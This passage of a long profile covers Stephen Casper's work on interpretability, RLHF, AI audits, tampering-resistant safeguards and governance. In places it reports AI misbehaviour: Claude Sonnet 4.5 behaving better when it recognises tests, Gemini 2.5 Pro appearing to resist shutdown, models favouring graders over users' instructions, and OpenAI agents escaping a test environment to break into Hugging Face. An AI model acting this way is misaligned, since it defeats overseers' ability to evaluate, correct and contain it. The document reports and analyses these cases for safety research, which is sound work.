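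These add up to 165%, so Casper expected the next paper to achieve 1.65 of them on average. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that if his colleagues got any one of these to work, they would probably publish that alone. The next paper might also report a negative result or not concern practical uses at all. "The next paper" was therefore a fragile criterion that depended on how a team divided its results between papers, and Shah recommended forecasting by date. Casper defended his total but promised not to complain too much if the next paper did one thing very well.

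Casper was also optimistic about the wider field. Nanda had set up a market on whether SAEs would beat baselines on a practical task within a year, and Casper thought its 63% probability was surprisingly low. It is unclear how the market resolved or whether Casper scored his eight forecasts. SAEs did have narrow successes. For example, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that when labelled data were scarce, disabling SAE features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for matching text.

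The prospect of success made Casper wonder whether he should have spent less time on the field's failures and more on what would happen if its tools worked. He expected the tools to favour defenders, because it should be easier to use them to remove an ability from a model than to add one. But companies could also use them to make models more capable, and he doubted that outsiders would be able to monitor this.

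Casper was still working in the field, however. In January 2025 he co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), an agenda for the field with about thirty authors. They included Nanda, several Anthropic researchers, and Heimersheim, who had helped to solve Casper's two challenges.

### SAEs against simple probes

The clearest test of Casper's optimism came in March 2025 from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent much of the previous year on SAEs. The researchers wanted a task that they could describe without mentioning interpretability and on which SAEs might have an advantage, so they chose detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the prompt contains a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safety training).

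The baseline was a linear probe, which can use all the numbers in the model's internal activity. The SAE versions could use only one or a few features. The researchers reasoned that a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data and would work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from training.

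The linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single-feature probe was worse, even after the team retrained the SAEs on chat data. Probes with five or more features nearly matched the linear probe on familiar prompts but transferred less well to new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. SAEs did help the researchers notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. They removed those differences, which may have helped the linear probe by keeping it from learning an accidental pattern.

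One task could easily be unrepresentative. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Nanda also co-authored this study. For each dataset, the researchers trained a classifier on the SAE features that differed most between the two answers. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, the usual linear probe.

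Their main comparison simulated an engineer who tries every available method on each dataset, picks the one that does best on validation data, and runs it on test data. The researchers tested whether the engineer did better with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the engineer chose an SAE probe on only 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Under harder conditions, with as few as two training examples or with one answer making up only 5% of the data, the engineer chose SAE probes more often, on up to 40 datasets, but average performance did not improve. SAE probes also failed to beat logistic regression when the researchers corrupted up to half of the training labels, and they often did worse on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training ones, for instance because they were in another language.

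An earlier write-up of this research was much more hopeful. The researchers became more negative when they found that ordinary probes could do the same things, including the interpretability case studies that had excited them most. Casper had warned about this in 2023. Another study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, examined whether a model recognises which questions it can answer. Linear probes beat SAE features on the kind of data used for training, and the SAE features transferred inconsistently to other kinds.

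Samuel Marks of Anthropic thought people were drawing the wrong lesson. He argued that even if an SAE broke a model's activity down perfectly into human concepts, a probe built on a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary one. He thought the experiments had tested a different and fairly doubtful idea, that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. He had been disappointed by the field's judgement in choosing applications. In his view, a fairer test would let people use their understanding, for example by discarding features they could see were irrelevant.

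Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this on three tasks, with a language model in place of the person. Discarding the features the model ranked least relevant improved performance on two of the tasks, but only slightly. Marks's own best example had also weakened by then, because other researchers had found that just deleting gendered words removed much of the gender bias in his toy task.

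Marks is right that a perfect SAE could lose to a linear probe, so these results can't settle whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. But Casper had asked whether engineers would be better off with the tools, and on these tasks they were not. Nanda replied to Marks that the probing results were only part of why he had changed his mind. He said that SAEs had also failed other practical tests and had many technical flaws, and that their successes seemed niche. He argued that good uses should be easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped.

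Some of the flaws may lie in the basic design. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) noted growing evidence in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that models arrange many concepts along curves or surfaces, while SAE research often assumes that each concept has its own separate direction. Better designs might fix this. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a researcher writing as agarriga called SAEs the best attempt so far at separating the concepts a language model uses, and wanted the work to continue even though SAEs had not helped in agarriga's own research.

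### Where internal tools have helped

SAEs have been more useful when researchers don't already know what they are looking for. While studying false answers with SAEs, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando came across some features that seemed to activate for people and things the model could recall facts about, and others that seemed to activate for those it couldn't. Turning these features up or down could make the model make up an answer when it would otherwise have declined to give one, or decline to answer simple questions. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda called SAEs "pretty great" for generating unexpected hypotheses but said simpler methods beat them when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The title of *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) draws the same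 distinction.

Amodei accepted in his essay that there was still a gap between "abstract theory" and "practical value". His main evidence that it was closing was an exercise in which one Anthropic team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise resembled Casper's trojan benchmark, but with a language model and a much subtler fault. Comparison with simpler methods was again a problem, because investigators could search the model's training data, a small part of which was plainly suspicious. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good alternative to SAEs. Amodei said that Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

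Anthropic's safety checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, before its release in 2025, are a better example of practical use. The model misbehaved 0% of the time on the company's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team took a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting real use, and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity. They subtracted this difference while the model ran, to make it less inclined to treat the situation as a test. It then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Working on the model's internals was useful to engineers here because ordinary testing had missed this misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) raised the possibility that the subtraction had directly caused some of the misbehaviour, but judged it unlikely. It also reported that SAEs had not beaten the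 simple subtraction, despite the effort put into them.

### Pragmatic interpretability, and Casper's part in it

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used the Sonnet case to explain its change of direction. In July 2025, Nanda had told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead, though he still expected the field to be useful as one safeguard among several. By December, his team had replaced the goal of complete reverse-engineering with what it called pragmatic interpretability. It advised researchers to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. The team also supported free exploration, but recommended checking after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, whether the resulting insights help with any such task.

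The team followed this advice when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. Like Bob in Casper's parable, the researchers needed no tools for examining the model's internals. They read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, it always complied.

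All this is very close to what Casper had argued in 2023, and the Google DeepMind team named him among nine people who had made these points earlier and influenced its thinking. The others included Marks, Greenblatt and Shlegeris, and the team was especially grateful to Shah. It also described its approach as broadly in line with what Casper, Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt had argued from outside the AI companies. Casper was therefore one influence among many, and the team's own disappointing year with SAEs clearly mattered a great deal too.

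Critics of the change include Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, who commented that people usually can't say in advance how a major discovery will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so. He feared that people who judged research by its likely impact would steer away from the deepest questions. Like Casper in 2023, the team accepted that some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven work, though its members disagreed about how much.

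## From RLHF and audits to governance, 2023 to 2026

Casper's interest in governance grew while he was still writing about interpretability. In June 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he had turned to AI safety in 2018 after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In 2022 and 2023 he came to think that the ability to govern AI well might be a bigger bottleneck than the technical tools for managing its risks. His LessWrong posts cover both subjects and include the interpretability sequence, as well as pieces on RLHF and on the similarities between AI companies and misaligned superintelligent AI. By 2026 he was spending about half his time on governance. He was also due to join the Harvard Kennedy School as an assistant professor of public policy, though a paper he led that August still listed him at MIT.

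### Training on human approval

By 2023, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the main way of turning a model that predicts internet text into an assistant. First, people rate the model's outputs, often by picking the better of two replies. Developers then train a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict those ratings. Finally, they adjust the language model, known at this stage as the policy, so that its outputs score highly. In symbols, they look for weights $\theta$ that maximise

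$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,\hat r(x)+\lambda(\theta,x)\,\big]$$

where $x$ is an output of the policy $\pi_\theta$ and $\hat r(x)$ is the reward model's score. The term $\lambda$ lowers the total if the policy drifts too far from the model it started as. Without it, language models often learn to write nonsense that happens to score well.

Casper, Davies and colleagues divided the weaknesses of RLHF into tractable and fundamental problems in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Better methods could fix a tractable problem within RLHF, but a fundamental one needs a different technique or another safeguard to compensate for it. Casper and his colleagues admitted that the division is not strict.

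One tractable problem with human feedback is that raters may see too little. In one experiment, people judged a robot hand from flat pictures, and the hand learned to move in front of the object, which looked to them like reaching for it. A fundamental problem is that people judge difficult work badly even with full information and unlimited time. People checking a model's summaries without a time limit missed over half of the critical errors.

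Comparing pairs of outputs also doesn't record how much better one is than the other. Suppose a rater always values action A at 1, but values action B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when the rater overlooks its merits. B averages 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so training favours A.

Reward models are hard to evaluate because developers rarely know the true reward to compare them with. Casper and colleagues considered this problem tractable, but they considered it a fundamental problem that a single reward function can't represent people who disagree. In the studies they cited, raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time. The usual methods treat such disagreement as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail.

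The trained policy also has problems. Reinforcement learning tends to make its outputs less varied, which is a tractable problem. A more fundamental problem is that a policy can learn the wrong goal even if every reward it received was correct, because two goals that always coincided in training may call for different actions in use.

Casper and colleagues recommended combining RLHF with safeguards that fail in different ways. They also asked companies to tell the public or auditors how they chose and trained their raters, handled disagreement, tested the reward model and the finished policy, and planned to catch failures after release.

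Developers have since moved away from relying on human raters alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes AI feedback, in which an existing model supplies the preferences. Casper and colleagues had warned that someone must then make sure the model giving the feedback is aligned. Developers also train models on tasks that a program can mark, such as maths problems and code that must pass tests. This avoids some human mistakes, but a model can still learn to produce whatever scores well. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research reported that its work with OpenAI had shown that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning proceeds.

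### What auditors need to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) addressed how much companies should let auditors see, and distinguished five kinds of access.

| Access | What auditors get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for any input they choose | Run test sets and search for failures by trial and error |
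| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Use that information to guide the search |
| De facto white-box | An interface for running any analysis without copying the weights | Use gradients, change internal activity, fine-tune, interpret |
| White-box | The whole model | All of the above, and copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, internal test results | Trace faults to their source and test what the company missed |

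Casper's criticism of mechanistic interpretability is compatible with wanting auditors to look inside models, because much of what they can do there requires no human-readable explanation. A program can use gradients, which measure how a result would change if each of many numbers changed slightly, to search for an input that makes the model fail. Fine-tuning on a few examples can reveal whether a model still has an ability that its developers tried to train away. Auditors can also disturb a model's internal activity directly, which may bring out failures whose triggers nobody would guess, such as those caused by trojans, which Casper had warned in June 2023 would escape black-box tests.

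Casper and colleagues counted interpretability among the benefits of white-box access, but they described its methods as imperfect. In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. The auditor uses a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity. If the probe can't tell whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers than a large number of even-handed answers would be, though the probe might be too weak to detect the difference. This test doesn't require the auditor to reverse-engineer the model.

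Companies worry that auditors could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues proposed three kinds of protection. Auditors could work through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, or work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do. Contracts and professional rules could also bind auditors to secrecy, as in financial auditing. The interface is the least developed of these ideas, because some combinations of internal data could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues added that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors.

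*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because black-box tests show how a system would behave, work regardless of its design, and carry fewer security risks. This is compatible with Casper's position, since a necessary minimum can still be too little for a rigorous audit.

How much the extra access helps depends on the audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, number of queries and computing capacity. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than access for estimating whether a classifier favoured one group over another. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another. Seeing a first hidden layer was crucial for detecting lies by four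 large language models, but deeper access added little, and more access didn't always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. The first two tasks used small classifiers built for the study, so those results may not carry over to commercial models.

### Access in 2026

In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, reported in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often still had only black-box access, and days rather than weeks to use it. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most, whereas under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

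That summer, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

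Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. The article linked to the 2024 audit paper among earlier criticisms of such testing. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had co-written the audit paper and helped solve Casper's two interpretability challenges.

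In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment, as Apollo Research recounts in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models and will publish its results.

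OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months, under rules that limit their access. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and the choice of partners in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but reached the same conclusion. Outside evaluators have more access than in 2024, but the companies still largely set the terms.

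### Safeguards that survive tampering

Casper's technical research also uses model internals without trying to explain them. In ordinary adversarial training, developers find inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to respond properly. In latent adversarial training, they disturb the model's internal activity to push it towards bad behaviour and train it to behave well anyway. The aim is to correct faults even if nobody has found an input that triggers them.

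Ordinary tests give only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) borrowed the engineering principle of testing a structure under more strain than it should ever meet. They altered the internal activity or weights of 65 models that had undergone training to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Some of these tests helped predict how well the models would resist prompt-based attacks, including kinds that their training had not covered. The researchers could also undo leading removal methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

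If knowledge is that hard to remove, developers might do better to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on potentially dangerous biology and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on what remained. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Casper had demanded competitive tools from interpretability researchers, and his own work meets that standard in this comparison with existing safeguards.

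Filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, and the tests measured proxy knowledge rather than the ability to cause harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues noted in a later survey, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), that filtering seemed to work for whole scientific fields but not for tendencies such as toxicity. Another team's filtering had proved ineffective on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss.

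The survey lists 16 open problems with open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Their developers can't recall them or monitor their use, and users can switch off any external filter. Casper and colleagues conceded that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make tampering harder. Casper told Shapira that if the field could make open models ten times more resistant to tampering, he might leave technical work for governance.

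### Slowing AI down

In his April 2025 essay *Smokescreen*, Casper (2025) compared corporate influence over AI research to that of the tobacco industry and argued that bad evidence was obstructing sensible policy. Companies that control much of the evidence about their products can delay regulation by demanding more evidence. Giving auditors wider access would make this tactic less effective.

He also doubts that careful companies can make AI safe by example. His main example is DALL-E 2, whose safeguards worked but did little to protect people from other models. OpenAI released the image generator in April 2022 with filtered training data, checks on prompts and images, and bans for abusive users. Casper told Shapira that he had never found evidence of any online community consistently using it to make non-consensual deepfakes. Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download,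 came out in August 2022, and its training data included a lot of pornography. Modified open image models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues.

Casper drew a similar conclusion from more recent failures. In 2025 ChatGPT became excessively flattering, and the Grok chatbot praised Hitler and later edited photographs to undress people when users asked. Casper thought researchers had known by the end of 2023 how to prevent all of these failures. He expects most AI disasters to come from people who ignore known precautions or intend harm.

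Casper puts the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction at 5% to 10%, and would welcome a treaty to slow AI development. If he could decide alone, he would slow it tenfold. In practice he favours taxes, stricter requirements and greater legal liability for AI companies. He acknowledged the argument against delay that society may cope better with failures while AI is still weak, but thought it best not to invite disruption.

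### Could alignment research make things worse?

Casper's most unusual position is that he would like to halt research on making superhuman systems do what their makers want. He includes scalable oversight, research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, although his 2023 RLHF paper had treated it as an open problem. He exempts research, such as his own, that removes dangerous abilities. He thinks this alignment research does nothing about malicious makers and gives companies material for safety washing, which he had accused Anthropic of.

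Casper's main argument draws on the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use, because they made power cheaper and people used more of it. Casper thinks companies will similarly build and deploy powerful systems more recklessly if alignment research makes each one safer, or merely makes it seem safer.

Whether total risk rises depends on two quantities. Let $N$ be the amount of use and $p$ the expected harm per use, so that total expected harm is $Np$. If alignment research changes these to $N'$ and $p'$, it makes matters worse only when

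$$\frac{N'}{N}>\frac{p}{p'}$$

If research cut harm per use by 90%, use would have to grow more than tenfold for total harm to increase. But Casper believes that most of the danger comes from misuse and from the power of AI companies. If alignment failures caused only a tenth of the harm, eliminating them would cut harm per use by just 10%, and a rise in use of little more than 11% would cancel the benefit. The argument is therefore much stronger for someone who shares his view of where the danger lies.

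Casper offered no estimate of either quantity. Only growth that alignment research causes should count, and companies have other reasons to expand, including profit and competition. If they would expand almost as fast without the research, halting it would mostly leave people with more dangerous systems. Casper's exemption for his own field is also questionable because better safeguards for open models could encourage companies to release more of them.

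Shapira, who puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50%, objected that Casper was assuming people would get to try again. A superintelligence that escaped control might leave no opportunity to correct the mistake. Casper agreed that he saw the world as more forgiving than Shapira did. He added that even a sudden catastrophe would probably start with someone reckless or malicious, rather than with the most responsible company using its best safeguards. Shapira also wants a pause, but called it unhelpful to tell the public that alignment researchers should do less. If there is only one chance, lowering the risk of the first such system matters more than any later growth in use.

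Alignment researchers also have a reason for their work that doesn't depend on a sudden takeover. Apollo Research warns that, long before any public release, a misaligned model could run without permission inside the company that built it or try to corrupt its successor. Apollo was arguing for closer evaluation, but the same danger is a reason to develop training that prevents such behaviour, and Apollo has tested some of OpenAI's attempts to do so. The Hugging Face break-in, a month after Casper's interview, began inside a leading developer. Casper could reply that ordinary precautions should have contained the agents, but containing them would not have explained why they tried to get out or made later agents less likely to try.
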